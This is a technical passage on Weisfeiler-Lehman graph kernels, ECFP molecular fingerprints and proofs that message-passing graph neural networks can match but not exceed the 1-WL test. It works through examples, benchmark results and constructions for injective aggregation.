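At $h=0$ all vertices have the same colour, so each of the 4 vertices in one graph matches each of the 4 in the other, and the kernel is 16. Round 1 compares degrees. Vertex 3 matches the star's centre, and the end of the tail matches each of the three leaves. These 4 matches bring the kernel to 20. In round 2 vertex 3 and the centre no longer match, because two of vertex 3's neighbours have degree 2 and all of the centre's have degree 1. The end of the tail still matches the three leaves, since each of these vertices has a single neighbour, of degree 3. This adds 3, for a total of 23. Round 3 adds nothing, because the neighbour of the tail's end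 now has colour $f$ and the neighbour of each leaf has colour $s$. The kernel stays at 23 for all $h \ge 2$.

The same total can be found by summing over pairs of vertices, one from each graph. Once two vertices have different colours, their colours stay different, so each pair contributes the number of rounds in which its colours match, counting round 0. The end of the tail matches each of the three leaves for three rounds, which contributes 9. Vertex 3 matches the centre for two rounds, and each of the other twelve pairs matches for one.

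Larger graphs have larger counts, so users often divide the kernel by $\sqrt{k(G,G)\,k(G',G')}$, which gives every graph a similarity of 1 to itself. For the two example graphs, the normalized similarity is $23/\sqrt{28\cdot 36}\approx 0.72$ at $h=2$ but only 0.24 at $h=10$. The later rounds reveal no new differences between the graphs, but each round increases $k(G,G)$ and $k(G',G')$. The choice of $h$ therefore also affects how much differences lower the similarity. Shervashidze and colleagues allow a separate non-negative weight for each round.

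### Cost and early results

The subtree kernel of Ramon and Gärtner, which allows partial matches between neighbourhoods, was already available in 2003. Its running time is proportional to height, because the calculation for each height reuses the values for the height below. The obstacle is that the running time also includes a factor of $4^d$, where $d$ is the largest degree. This factor is 256 for a carbon atom with four neighbours and about a million for a vertex with ten.

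1-WL replaces the partial matching with table lookups, so each round takes time linear in the number of edges. A data set of $N$ graphs with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges each needs only one run with a shared table, which takes $O(Nhm)$ time. The inner products of all pairs then take $O(N^2hn)$, because a graph has at most $n$ non-zero counts per round. On synthetic data with up to a thousand graphs, Shervashidze and colleagues found that this second term added little to the running time.

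"Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels" (2011) tested the kernel with support vector machines, which look for a boundary between classes in the space of feature vectors. The data sets included MUTAG; NCI1, with 4,110 compounds screened for activity against lung cancer cells; ENZYMES, with 600 proteins in six classes; and D&D, with 1,178 proteins classified as enzymes or non-enzymes. The number of iterations, $h$, was chosen between 0 and 10 using the training data. The table gives accuracy and total computing time.

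| Kernel counts | MUTAG | NCI1 | ENZYMES | D&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtree patterns (1-WL) | 82.1%, 6 s | 82.2%, 7 min | 52.2%, 20 s | 79.8%, 11 min |
| Partly matching subtrees (Ramon and Gärtner) | 85.7%, 40 min | 61.9%, 81 days | 13.4%, 38 days | 57.3%, 103 days |
| Random walks | 80.7%, 12 s | 64.3%, 9 days | 21.7%, 12 min | 71.7%, 48 days |
| Three-vertex subgraphs | 75.6%, 3 s | 66.0%, 1 min | 32.7%, 25 s | 78.6%, 30 min |
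| Shortest paths | 87.3%, 2 s | 73.5%, 5 min | 41.7%, 5 s | 78.5%, 23 h |

The speed result is clear on the large proteins of D&D, some of which have thousands of vertices, but the accuracy results are more mixed. Subtree patterns beat the older kernels by almost nine points on NCI1 and by over ten on ENZYMES, but by only about one on D&D. On MUTAG they were less accurate than both shortest paths and partial matching, though the dataset has only 188 molecules, so the five-point gap to shortest paths is about ten molecules. The comparison with Ramon and Gärtner's kernel was also uneven, because that kernel was so slow that Shervashidze and colleagues stopped at height 2. Its 13.4% accuracy on ENZYMES is below the 17% expected from guessing, so partial matching itself may not be the cause of that poor result.

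Colours can also serve as labels for other kernels. Counting shortest paths between vertices by their colours instead of their original labels raised accuracy on ENZYMES to 59.1%, but the same calculation on D&D took 484 days of computing time.

These classifiers are useful for explanation because they score a graph as a weighted sum of its pattern counts plus a constant. Each pattern has one weight, which is the amount that one more occurrence changes the score. Patterns that never occurred in training have no weight, so the classifier ignores them in new graphs. The weights are derived from the training graphs without searching for a few informative patterns, although *Learning subtree pattern importance for Weisfeiler-Lehman based graph kernels* (2021) adds learned importances.

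### Molecular fingerprints

In chemistry, the pattern-count vector takes the form of the extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP). *Sort & Slice* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) credits its key ideas to Morgan's 1965 method and its full technical description to Rogers and Hahn in 2010. Every atom starts with a number that encodes its element and other basic properties. In each round, a hash function, which turns input of any length into a number in a fixed range, combines the atom's number with those of its neighbours to give the atom a new number. The range has $2^{32}$ values, about four billion, so two different inputs seldom get the same number. The radius of the fingerprint is the number of rounds. At radius 2, the fingerprint covers the starting numbers and those from both rounds, and it records either which numbers occur or how often each occurs.

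Each number identifies a subtree pattern, because the calculation passes on only the information that 1-WL passes on. Chemists usually describe the number as a circular substructure, meaning everything within a certain distance of an atom, but two different circular substructures can share a number unless the atoms' starting numbers already differ.

Four billion positions are too many for most learning software, so a second step folds the fingerprint into a short vector, usually of 1,024 or 2,048 positions. This step divides each pattern's number by the vector's length and uses the remainder as the position. Unrelated patterns can then be assigned the same position, which is called a collision.

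*Hash Collisions in Molecular Fingerprints* (2025) measures how much harm this does. Among 10,000 random pairs of molecules, Virany and Tripp found on average 4.9 collisions per pair at length 512, 2.4 at 1,024, 1.4 at 2,048 and 0.5 at 4,096. They measured similarity by the Tanimoto formula, which compares the two counts of each pattern and divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. For the triangle with a tail and the star, with heights up to 2, it gives $7/17\approx 0.41$. Collisions inflate the similarity because they make different patterns look shared. At length 1,024, they raised the average similarity from 0.167 to 0.183.

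Virany and Tripp then predicted how strongly molecules bind to five proteins in simulation. Exact fingerprints beat the best folded ones on all five, but only by 0.006 to 0.017 in $R^2$, the share of variation the predictions explain. When the same models guided a search for strongly binding molecules, exact fingerprints brought no significant gain.

The third option was Sort & Slice, which keeps the patterns that are most common in a reference collection and drops the rest. It matched the exact fingerprint on two proteins, did worse on two, and did better on the hardest one, scoring 0.480 against 0.470. It did best there with only 512 patterns. This suggests that rare patterns may sometimes add more noise than information, but the reference collection overlapped with the test molecules, which may have given the method an advantage.

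Folding is a bigger problem for explanation than for accuracy, where the losses are small. When two or more unrelated patterns collide at one position, they share a single weight, and there may be no way to tell which of them mattered. Exact counts and Sort & Slice avoid this problem.

### Fingerprints against learned embeddings

Networks trained on millions of molecules have not made such counts obsolete. In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 24 pretrained neural networks and four fingerprints on 25 classification tasks, including toxicity and activity against HIV. Without changing the networks' weights, they trained the same simple classifiers on each network's embeddings and on the fingerprints. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above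 a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

The count version of ECFP averaged 79.95%. In a statistical test, one of the other 27 methods was better, nine were practically equivalent and 17 were worse. The better method was CheMeleon, a message-passing network that averaged 81.17%. On 11 further data sets, CheMeleon averaged 82.13% and ECFP 80.98%, but a second test, which accounted for the spread of the results, was inconclusive about whether CheMeleon had an advantage large enough to matter. ECFP was faster, processing 10,000 molecules in 0.8 seconds on ordinary processors, while CheMeleon took 9.9 seconds on a graphics processor.

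Networks built on GIN did not do particularly well. MolE was practically equivalent to ECFP, but three others were worse, and ContextPred came last of all with 72.09%. With suitable weights, GIN can separate every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates, so the ability to distinguish patterns evidently does not guarantee useful embeddings. CheMeleon passes messages between bonds rather than atoms and prevents a message from returning directly to where it came from. This resembles the smaller trees of Krebs and Verbitsky, which separate no more vertices than full patterns do. CheMeleon's advantage may come more from its pretraining, in which it learned to predict a large set of chemical descriptors.

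The benchmark shows that a vocabulary of shallow subtree patterns keeps much of the information these tasks require. It does not show that pattern counts beat networks in general, because Praski and colleagues did not adjust the networks to each task, as many users do, and small data sets favour simple features.

### Too many patterns, too few matches

Counting subtree patterns works well for molecules because their atoms have few neighbours and the same local arrangements often recur. In denser graphs, the number of patterns quickly becomes unmanageable. Schulz and colleagues counted the distinct patterns in several collections of unlabelled social networks.

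| Collection | Vertices in total | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (1,000 graphs) | about 20,000 | 1 | 65 | 2,931 | 3,595 |
| REDDIT (2,000 graphs) | about 859,000 | 1 | 565 | 72,000 | 244,000 |
| EGONETS-4 (200 graphs) | about 52,000 | 1 | 209 | 51,000 | 51,000 |

At height 3, a pattern in REDDIT occurs at only 3.5 vertices on average. In EGONETS-4, a set of dense networks, each linking one user's contacts, almost every vertex has a unique pattern at height 2. Two graphs then share almost no patterns above height 1, so the kernel can use hardly anything except degrees. Such patterns would be just as useless for explanation, since a rule about a pattern that occurs once in the data does not apply to any other graph.

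The underlying problem is that patterns match completely or not at all, so a vertex with 20 neighbours is as different from one with 21 as from one with 2. Errors also spread, because one added edge changes the colours of its two endpoints in round 1, those of their neighbours in round 2, and so on.

Schulz and colleagues tested how adding random edges affects the subtree kernel's accuracy on synthetic graphs of 128 vertices. Each graph came from one of two slightly different templates, and the task was to identify the template. The kernel was always right on the original graphs, but did no better than chance after they added 100 random edges to each one.

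*Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) accepts pattern counts as an explainable representation but objects that they are high-dimensional and ignore node features. The second objection only partly applies to 1-WL, which does use discrete labels such as chemical elements. Measured quantities such as electric charge are harder to use, because two atoms whose charges differ only in the fourth decimal place would start with different colours.

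### Allowing near matches

One remedy is to measure how far apart two patterns are. Schulz and colleagues count the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Each change relabels a node, removes a leaf or adds one. The root must stay the root, and children must stay below their parents. To compute the distance, one matches the branches below the two roots so that the total number of changes is as small as possible. Every node in an unmatched branch counts as one change, and each matched pair of branches is compared in the same way. The general edit distance between such trees is NP-hard to compute, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it, but these restrictions make the calculation feasible.

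In the worked example, vertex 3 and the star's centre first got different labels in round 2. The children of vertex 3 have two, two and one leaves, while those of the centre have one leaf each. Removing two leaves from vertex 3's tree makes the trees equal, so the distance between them is 2. The distance from vertex 1 to the centre is 5, but 1-WL shows only that the vertices in each pair differ, not by how much.

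The method then groups similar patterns into clusters and counts the clusters instead. On the noisy synthetic graphs, its accuracy stayed at 100% even with 100 added edges. On the densest social networks, it beat the best competing kernel by more than 20 points but took about 70 minutes, compared with 44 seconds for the ordinary subtree kernel. It did not improve results on molecules, and on NCI1 it was about four points behind the best method. Counting near matches therefore helps most where exact matches are rare. It also makes the features harder to describe, because each cluster covers many trees and its centre is usually an average that matches no actual tree.

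A different approach keeps the colours but changes how the graphs are compared. In the worked example, the end of the tail contributed 9 of the 23 points because it matched all three leaves at once. According to Morris and colleagues, several later kernels instead look for the best matching between the vertices of two graphs. *Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (Togninalli, Ghisu and colleagues, 2019) does this with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another over the shortest average distance. The distance between two vertices is the share of rounds in which their colours differ, and each vertex of a graph carries an equal part of the total weight.

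For the triangle with a tail and the star, with rounds 0 to 2, the best plan sends the end of the tail to one leaf at distance 0. It sends vertex 3 to the centre at distance $1/3$, because their colours differ in one round of three, and vertices 1 and 2 to the remaining leaves at distance $2/3$ each. The average is $5/12$. The end of the tail can no longer count three times, but colours are compared as strictly as before. With $h$ rounds after round 0, the distance between two vertices can take only $h+2$ values, and if all vertices differ from round 1 on, all pairs are equally far apart. In the experiments of Schulz and colleagues, this kernel failed on the noisy graphs just as the original one did.

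Bause and Kriege (2022), in *Gradual Weisfeiler-Leman*, change the refinement step. They observe that on many data sets the colouring is stable after a few rounds and learning works best with even fewer, which suggests that the colours separate too fast. They replace the injective relabelling with a clustering of neighbourhoods, so that similar vertices keep the same colour for longer. This gives a finer scale of similarity, with more steps between "same label" and "same stable colour". However, a colour after $t$ rounds no longer corresponds exactly to a single pattern of height $t$, and the translation into trees and formulas depends on that correspondence.

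### Counting inside a larger graph

Sometimes the object to classify is a subgraph, such as a group of proteins within the network of known protein interactions. In *Generalizing Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels to Subgraphs*, Kim and Oh (2024) run 1-WL on the subgraph together with everything within $k$ steps of it, but count colours only at the subgraph's own vertices. The colours describe the subgraph's internal structure when $k=0$, and its vertices' positions in the whole graph when $k$ equals the largest distance in that graph.

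More surroundings do not always mean more information. In a ring of six, all vertices have the same colour, so with the whole ring in view a pair of neighbours looks the same as a pair of vertices two steps apart. With $k=0$ the first pair is an edge and the second is two isolated points, which 1-WL separates in one round. Kim and Oh therefore add the kernels for the smallest and largest $k$. On a synthetic task about how densely connected the neighbourhoods of a subgraph's vertices are, internal colours alone scored 87.0, global colours alone 39.1, and the two together 91.3. (The scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum.)

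The combined kernel scored higher than neural networks designed for subgraphs on four of eight benchmarks and tied at 100 on a fifth. One of the four leads, 64.8 to 63.7 on protein interactions, is smaller than the network's variation between runs. On the four real data sets, the kernel took 4 to 25 seconds to train without a graphics processor, while the fastest network took 15 to 37 seconds with one.

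The kernel fell furthest behind the best network on a task that depends on what fraction of the possible edges between a subgraph and its surroundings are present. The kernel scored 60.0 and the network 93.5. Adding features based on random walks raised the kernel's score to 96.0 on this task but did not help on the others.

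## Why message passing can match 1-WL but not exceed it

Unlike pattern counts, which follow a fixed procedure, a message-passing network gets its weights from training and could respond to a graph in many different ways. Even so, a theorem shows that no such network can distinguish two graphs that 1-WL cannot. Xu and colleagues and, independently, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues published this result in October 2018, the latter in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*.

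The theorem's upper bound holds for every message-passing network, whatever its weights. If two vertices have the same colour after $L$ rounds of 1-WL, they have the same embedding after $L$ layers, and 1-WL-equivalent graphs get the same output. The lower bound is that, for any two graphs that 1-WL separates, some message-passing network gives different outputs.

### Equal colours force equal embeddings

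The proof of the upper bound goes by induction on the number of layers. Let $v$ and $w$ be two vertices, in the same graph or in different ones. At $t=0$ the embeddings encode the labels, so equal colours mean equal vectors. Suppose the claim holds for $t$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. Relabelling is injective, so after $t$ rounds $v$ and $w$ had the same colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By the induction hypothesis, $h_v^{(t)}=h_w^{(t)}$. Pairing each neighbour of $v$ with an equally coloured neighbour of $w$ also pairs equal vectors, so

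$$\{\!\{\,h_u^{(t)}:u\in N(v)\,\}\!\}=\{\!\{\,h_u^{(t)}:u\in N(w)\,\}\!\}.$$

The aggregation and the update therefore have the same inputs at both vertices, so $h_v^{(t+1)}=h_w^{(t+1)}$. If every colour occurs equally often in two graphs, the readout also has the same input for both and returns the same output.

The argument does not depend on the weights, the length of the vectors or the kind of aggregation, so neither more training nor a larger network can take message passing beyond 1-WL. Since equal colours mean equal subtree patterns, the argument also shows that a vertex's embedding after $L$ layers is a function of its pattern of height $L$ (height $L+1$ for GCN), and the weights determine which function. The output for a whole graph is likewise a function of its pattern counts. Anything a message-passing network has learned about graphs can therefore be expressed in terms of subtree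 patterns, although the expression may be far too long to read.

### Injective layers keep every distinction

For the lower bound, suppose that the aggregation and the update are both injective on the inputs that occur. Then, by induction, vertices with different colours always have different embeddings. This holds at $t=0$ if different labels have different vectors. If $v$ and $w$ have different colours after $t+1$ rounds, then after $t$ rounds either their own colours differed or their neighbours' multisets of colours did. In the first case, their own vectors differed. In the second, their neighbours' multisets of vectors differed too, because each colour had its own vector, so the injective aggregation gives different summaries. Either way, the update has different inputs and returns different embeddings. If the readout is also injective, graphs with different colour counts get different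 outputs.

The lower bound then depends only on whether a neural network can compute an injective function of a multiset. *Message-passing graph persistence* (Franco, Moura and colleagues, 2026) still describes injectivity as a standard idealisation of the theory. Most later work on the theorem is about how closely real networks can approach injectivity.

### Sums that keep every count

Adding the neighbours' labels as plain numbers is not injective, since $\{\!\{1,3\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,2\}\!\}$ both add up to 4. One-hot vectors avoid this problem. Each has one position per possible label, with a 1 for the vertex's own label and 0 elsewhere. With three labels, the first multiset adds up to $(1,0,1)$ and the second to $(0,2,0)$. Each entry of the sum is the number of neighbours with that label, so the sum determines the multiset.

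A single number can also record the counts if each count has its own digit. Suppose no vertex has more than nine neighbours, and replace the labels 1, 2 and 3 with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The multisets {1, 3} and {2, 2} then add up to 0.101 and 0.02, where each decimal digit is the count of one label. Xu and colleagues use this encoding in their proof, with a base larger than the number of neighbours any vertex can have.

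Different neighbourhoods can again have the same sum at the next layer, because the vectors being added are no longer one-hot. With two labels, a vertex whose neighbours hold $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ gets the total $(2,2)$, as does a vertex whose neighbours both hold $(1,1)$. A layer must therefore recode its sums before the next layer adds them.

### What the mean and the maximum lose

Networks often take the mean or the elementwise maximum of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum. The table shows the results for three multisets, with $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$.

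| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ | $(2,1)$ | $(2/3,1/3)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $\{\!\{a,a,b,b\}\!\}$ | $(2,2)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ | $(1,1)$ |

The mean depends only on the proportions of the labels, so it is the same for $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{a,a,b,b\}\!\}$. The maximum depends only on which labels occur, so it is the same for any multisets with the same distinct labels, whatever their counts. Recoding $a$ and $b$ beforehand does not help, because the argument works for any two vectors.

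A sum can express "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$", a mean "at least a fraction $r$ of the neighbours satisfy $\varphi$", and a maximum "some neighbour satisfies $\varphi$". *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) proves that each kind of network can compute exactly the properties definable with its kind of statement, if a different network is allowed for each graph size. Under that condition, sum networks are strictly more expressive than mean networks, which are strictly more expressive than maximum networks.

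The loss is greatest in unlabelled graphs, where taking the mean or maximum leaves all vertices with at least one neighbour identical. Xu and colleagues tested this on two collections of unlabelled discussion threads from Reddit, with two and five classes to predict. Networks with sums reached 92.4% and 57.5% accuracy, while networks with means scored 50.0% and 20.0%, the same as guessing. Supplying each vertex's degree as a feature raised the accuracy of networks with means to 71.2% and 41.3%. On the labelled molecules of NCI1, the gap was small, with 82.7% for sums and 80.9% for means. Proportions distinguish neighbourhoods almost as well as counts when neighbours' features seldom repeat.

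### How GIN follows from the proof

GIN is designed to meet these conditions. It sums the neighbours' vectors because a sum can preserve how many times each vector occurs, and its MLP recodes the result for the next layer. Xu and colleagues expect the MLP to learn a suitable code because an MLP with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

They also show why a single layer of weights may not be enough. If the layer multiplies its input by a weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its output for positive inputs is proportional to the input. The outputs for $\{\!\{1,1,1,1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3\}\!\}$ therefore have the same sum for every weight. Subtracting 1 before applying ReLU would separate them, with sums of 0 and 3, but the proof covers layers without such a constant. In practice, sum networks with single-layer recoding still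 reached 90.0% on the two-class Reddit task and 82.0% on NCI1, within 2.4 points of GIN on both.

The factor $1+\epsilon$ distinguishes the vertex's own vector from its neighbours' vectors. Suppose a single edge joins a vertex labelled $a$ to a vertex labelled $b$, and let $f$ be the code. With $\epsilon=0$, both vertices get the total $f(a)+f(b)$, so they have the same embedding despite their different labels. An irrational $\epsilon$ prevents this if the codes are rational, like the decimals above. If two vertices with different labels $c$ and $c'$ had equal totals, then $\epsilon\,(f(c)-f(c'))$ would equal a difference between sums of rational numbers. That difference is rational, but an irrational number times a non-zero rational one is irrational. Computers store only rational numbers, but with one-hot codes, a factor larger than the number of neighbours also works, because only the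 entry for the vertex's own label can then exceed that number. In the experiments, training $\epsilon$ brought no gain over fixing it at zero.

### What the starting features may contain

The upper bound assumes that vertices with the same starting colour have the same starting vector. Vertex identifiers break this assumption. If the vertices of a six-ring and of two separate triangles each carry the numbers 1 to 6, vertex 1 has neighbours 2 and 6 in the ring but 2 and 3 in its triangle, so one layer can tell the graphs apart. 1-WL could do so too if it started from the same numbers. However, renumbering the ring may change the network's output, although the graph is the same. Positional inputs, which describe where a vertex lies in the graph, also add information that 1-WL's starting labels lack, so they can separate vertices that 1-WL would colour the same.

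Message passing can exceed 1-WL if the vertices start with random features. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) cites a theorem by Abboud and colleagues about networks that sum over neighbours and start from random numbers between 0 and 1. For any property that does not depend on how the vertices are numbered, any maximum graph size and any permitted error rate, some such network computes the property within that error rate. The numbering does not affect the network's output on average, but two runs on the same graph can disagree. The subtree patterns of the original labels also no longer determine the output, so they are no longer guaranteed to be enough to explain it.

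The lower bound also assumes that the features come from a countable set, one whose members can be listed one after another. Chemical elements form such a set, but measured quantities such as electric charge can take any value in a range. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that an MLP may be unable to approximate the ideal code and stay injective if there are infinitely many possible labels. With continuous labels, even the ideal code needs several aggregators. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), aggregating real-valued features injectively requires as many aggregators as the vertex has neighbours.

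*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) shows that when each neighbour's features are a vector of $d$ real numbers, an injective sum over up to $n$ neighbours needs at least $nd$ numbers, and $2nd+1$ are enough for the networks studied. For an atom with up to four neighbours and three measured properties each, the minimum is therefore between 12 and 25 numbers. If the labels are countable, one number is enough, but the $2nd+1$ bound holds without that assumption.

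### As many layers as rounds

A network with $L$ layers cannot use a difference that first appears in round $L+1$. For example, vertex 1 of the triangle with a tail and vertex $x$ of its acyclic lookalike have the same pattern of height 2 but different patterns of height 3. Every two-layer network without extra degree information gives them the same embedding, but a third layer can separate them.

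Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) point out in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* that the equivalence with 1-WL assumes unlimited depth, and that two effects limit depth in practice. In oversmoothing, repeated aggregation makes the embeddings of different vertices increasingly similar. In oversquashing, information from a rapidly growing number of distant vertices has to fit into one vector of fixed size.

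Many graphs do not need a deep network, however. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, ran 1-WL on random graphs and on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific publications, and the colouring always stabilised within five rounds. Still, the construction of Morris and colleagues uses two layers per round if each layer contains only a single step of weights followed by ReLU.

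### Width and precision

Injectivity also requires vectors with enough entries. Morris and colleagues give the colours linearly independent vectors, so no colour's vector is a weighted sum of the others, and each sum of these vectors corresponds to only one combination of counts. However, $n$ independent vectors need at least $n$ entries each, and a graph with $n$ vertices can have $n$ colours. Their construction uses weights that depend on the graph and vectors with up to $2n$ entries, half for the original labels and half for the current colours. For a graph with a thousand vertices, that is up to 2,000 entries, while networks in use typically have a few hundred.

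Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, observe that full linear independence is more than the proof needs. Neighbours come in whole numbers, so it is enough that no combination with rational weights gives zero. Single numbers can satisfy this. For example, if two labels have the codes $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$, a total of $2\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ can only mean two neighbours of the first kind and one of the second. Their layer computes

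$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\sigma(\gamma x_v),\qquad x_v=n\,h_v^{(t)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t)}.$$

The vertex's own value is the only one that occurs at least $n$ times in $x_v$, so $x_v$ determines both that value and the multiset of the neighbours' values. But the new numbers may no longer be independent. For example, the totals $2\sqrt2$, $2\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ are all different, but the first two add up to twice the third. Scaling by $\gamma$ and applying a suitable function $\sigma$ restores independence for all but countably many values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The vectors therefore need only one entry, which Amir and colleagues had already proved with a harder proof.

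A single real number can hold unlimited information in its digits, so Bravo and colleagues measured how many bits their network needed. They drew 50 random values of $\gamma$ and ran a version for unlabelled graphs on two collections of 300 random graphs with 50 to 250 vertices. In each collection, the network reproduced the 1-WL classes on every graph for at least 44 of the 50 values. For graphs of up to 3,000 vertices, the number of bits needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the graph size.

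Aamand and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound of this kind for a different design that uses ReLU. Each colour gets a random bit, and each vertex adds up its neighbours' bits. Two different multisets of colours give different totals with probability at least one half. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of confusing them to less than one in a million. Another random function turns the totals into a short new code for the next round. Storing a random bit for every possible code would take a large table, so a small network computes pseudorandom bits as needed.

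The randomness is in the weights, which all vertices share, so it does not identify individual vertices and the upper bound still holds. On Cora, 35-bit codes reproduced the 1-WL classes in all 30 trials, although this experiment simulated the calculation with truly random bits rather than running a neural network.

The constructions compare as follows for graphs with $n$ vertices.

| Construction | Each vertex sends | Parameters per layer | The same weights work for |
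|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | up to about $n$ numbers | about $2^n$ or more | all graphs of this size |
| Morris and colleagues | up to $2n$ numbers | polynomial in $n$ | one given graph |
| Aamand and colleagues | about $\log n$ bits | polynomial in $\log n$ | each graph of this size, with a small chance of error |
| Bravo and colleagues | one real number | one ($\gamma$) | all graphs of this size, with exact arithmetic |

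Aamand and colleagues estimated the parameter count in the first row, since the original proof relies on a general approximation theorem that does not limit the size of the MLP. They also prove that the number of bits in their own row is close to the minimum. In a collection of separate stars of different sizes, each vertex must learn the size of its star within two rounds, which requires some vertex to send on the order of $\log n$ bits.

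### The activation function

A layer's activation function $\sigma$ is the function it applies to each number. The one-number constructions need a non-polynomial activation that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the sine qualify. ReLU does not, because no power series describes it around zero, where its two straight pieces meet.

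Any finite ReLU network with a single number as input also computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. If the last bend comes before 101, the function $f$ is a straight line from there on. Then $f(101)+f(103)=2f(102)$, so the sum is the same for $\{\!\{101,103\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{102,102\}\!\}$, which is the same kind of collision as between $\{\!\{1,3\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,2\}\!\}$. A larger network can move the collision to larger numbers but cannot remove it. Amir and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for vectors of integers and of real numbers, whatever the size of the network.

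Polynomials fail for a similar reason. The multisets $\{\!\{1,5,6\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3,7\}\!\}$ have the same size, the same sum and the same sum of squares, so every quadratic function $f$ gives them the same total.

ReLU networks don't have this difficulty when the labels come from a finite set, and in practice a little extra width usually overcomes it. Amir and colleagues compared networks with 1-WL on 600 benchmark graphs. With one number per vertex, networks using the three analytic activations they tried never failed, while ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs. ReLU networks failed on five graphs with 50 numbers per vertex and on none with 100.

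### The readout

Even perfect vertex embeddings cannot help classify graphs if the readout discards the differences between them. For example, the triangle with a tail and its eight-vertex lookalike have the same colours in the same proportions. 1-WL separates them by the number of vertices of each colour, but a network with a mean readout gives both the same output, whatever its weights. So does a network with a maximum readout, because the same colours occur in both graphs.

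A sum readout can separate graphs with different colour counts, but like the sum over neighbours, it needs suitable codes. If the final codes are linearly independent over the rationals, as in the construction of Bravo and colleagues, different colour counts always give different totals.

More distinguishing power does not always improve accuracy on new data. Xu and colleagues used a mean readout for their social network datasets, including the Reddit threads, because it gave better test accuracy than the sum. With that readout, the models could not separate graphs whose colours occur in the same proportions, even though their layers used sums.

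### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Message-passing networks are as powerful as 1-WL" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that for any given graphs, some network matches 1-WL on them. Morris and colleagues proved this, and their result also covers pairs of graphs, because two graphs can count as one graph with two unconnected parts. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) extends the result to any finite collection of graphs and shows how one sufficiently wide network can turn every colour in the collection into a one-hot vector. A sum readout then gives the exact pattern counts, so the network can reproduce the features of the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel.

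A stronger claim is that one network with fixed weights can match 1-WL on graphs of all sizes. Theorists call this the uniform setting. In the non-uniform setting, the network may change with the size of the graph. The uniform claim is false for finite ReLU networks that sum over neighbors. In one example, the root of one tree has two children with 101 and 103 leaves, and the root of another has two children with 102 leaves each. 1-WL separates the roots after two rounds. In a two-layer network, the first layer gives each child an embedding that is piecewise linear in its number of leaves. If the last bend comes by 101 leaves, the embeddings for 101 and 103 leaves add up to twice the embedding for 102, so the two roots get equal embeddings. If the last bend comes later, larger trees give the same result.

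The prospects are better with analytic activations and exact arithmetic, although no computer has the unlimited precision this requires. Bravo and colleagues describe their network as fully uniform, but the layer in their proof contains the graph size $n$ as a weight, so it changes with graph size. Their simpler layer for unlabelled graphs leaves out $n$, and they predict that almost any single $\gamma$ works there for every graph.

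The uniform setting also changes the comparison between aggregators. A sum network can distinguish every pair of multisets that a mean network can, but it cannot always compute the mean. Suppose a vertex has $k$ neighbours labelled $a$ and $l$ labelled $b$, none of which has other neighbours. A fixed ReLU network with sums computes a function of $k$ and $l$ that is a polynomial on each of finitely many regions. The fraction $k/(k+l)$ does not have this form, so no such network can compute it exactly for all $k$ and $l$, whereas a single mean layer can. For graphs of limited size there are only finitely many fractions, so a large enough sum network could memorise them.

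Mean networks are also less expressive in the uniform setting, where one fixed network must handle graphs of every size. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* shows this for properties expressible in monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of vertices as well as single vertices. Among these properties, fixed mean networks express less than the logic of fractions, which matches mean networks when each graph size can have its own network. The ranking of the three aggregators therefore depends on whether the network may change with graph size.

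Neither half of the theorem implies that training will find weights that match 1-WL, because both halves are about which weights exist. Bravo and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with four numbers per vertex reached more than 90% accuracy on some data sets but only about 30% on others. One number per vertex is enough in principle, so they suggest that the poor results may come from training rather than from a lack of distinguishing power.

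### Does the equivalence matter with limited resources?

The equivalence may have little bearing on real computation. The first proofs allowed vectors whose length grows with the graph, an MLP of exponential size, or weights chosen for a single graph. Real networks have a fixed width, a few layers and 16 or 32 bits per number. Grohe wrote in 2021 that the size, depth and width of the networks needed closer study.

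Aamand and colleagues answer part of this objection. They show that codes whose length grows with $\log n$ and layers whose size is polynomial in $\log n$ are enough to match 1-WL with high probability, so the exponential size in the early proofs was unnecessary. However, their network still needs as many layers as 1-WL has rounds, and they construct its weights instead of learning them.

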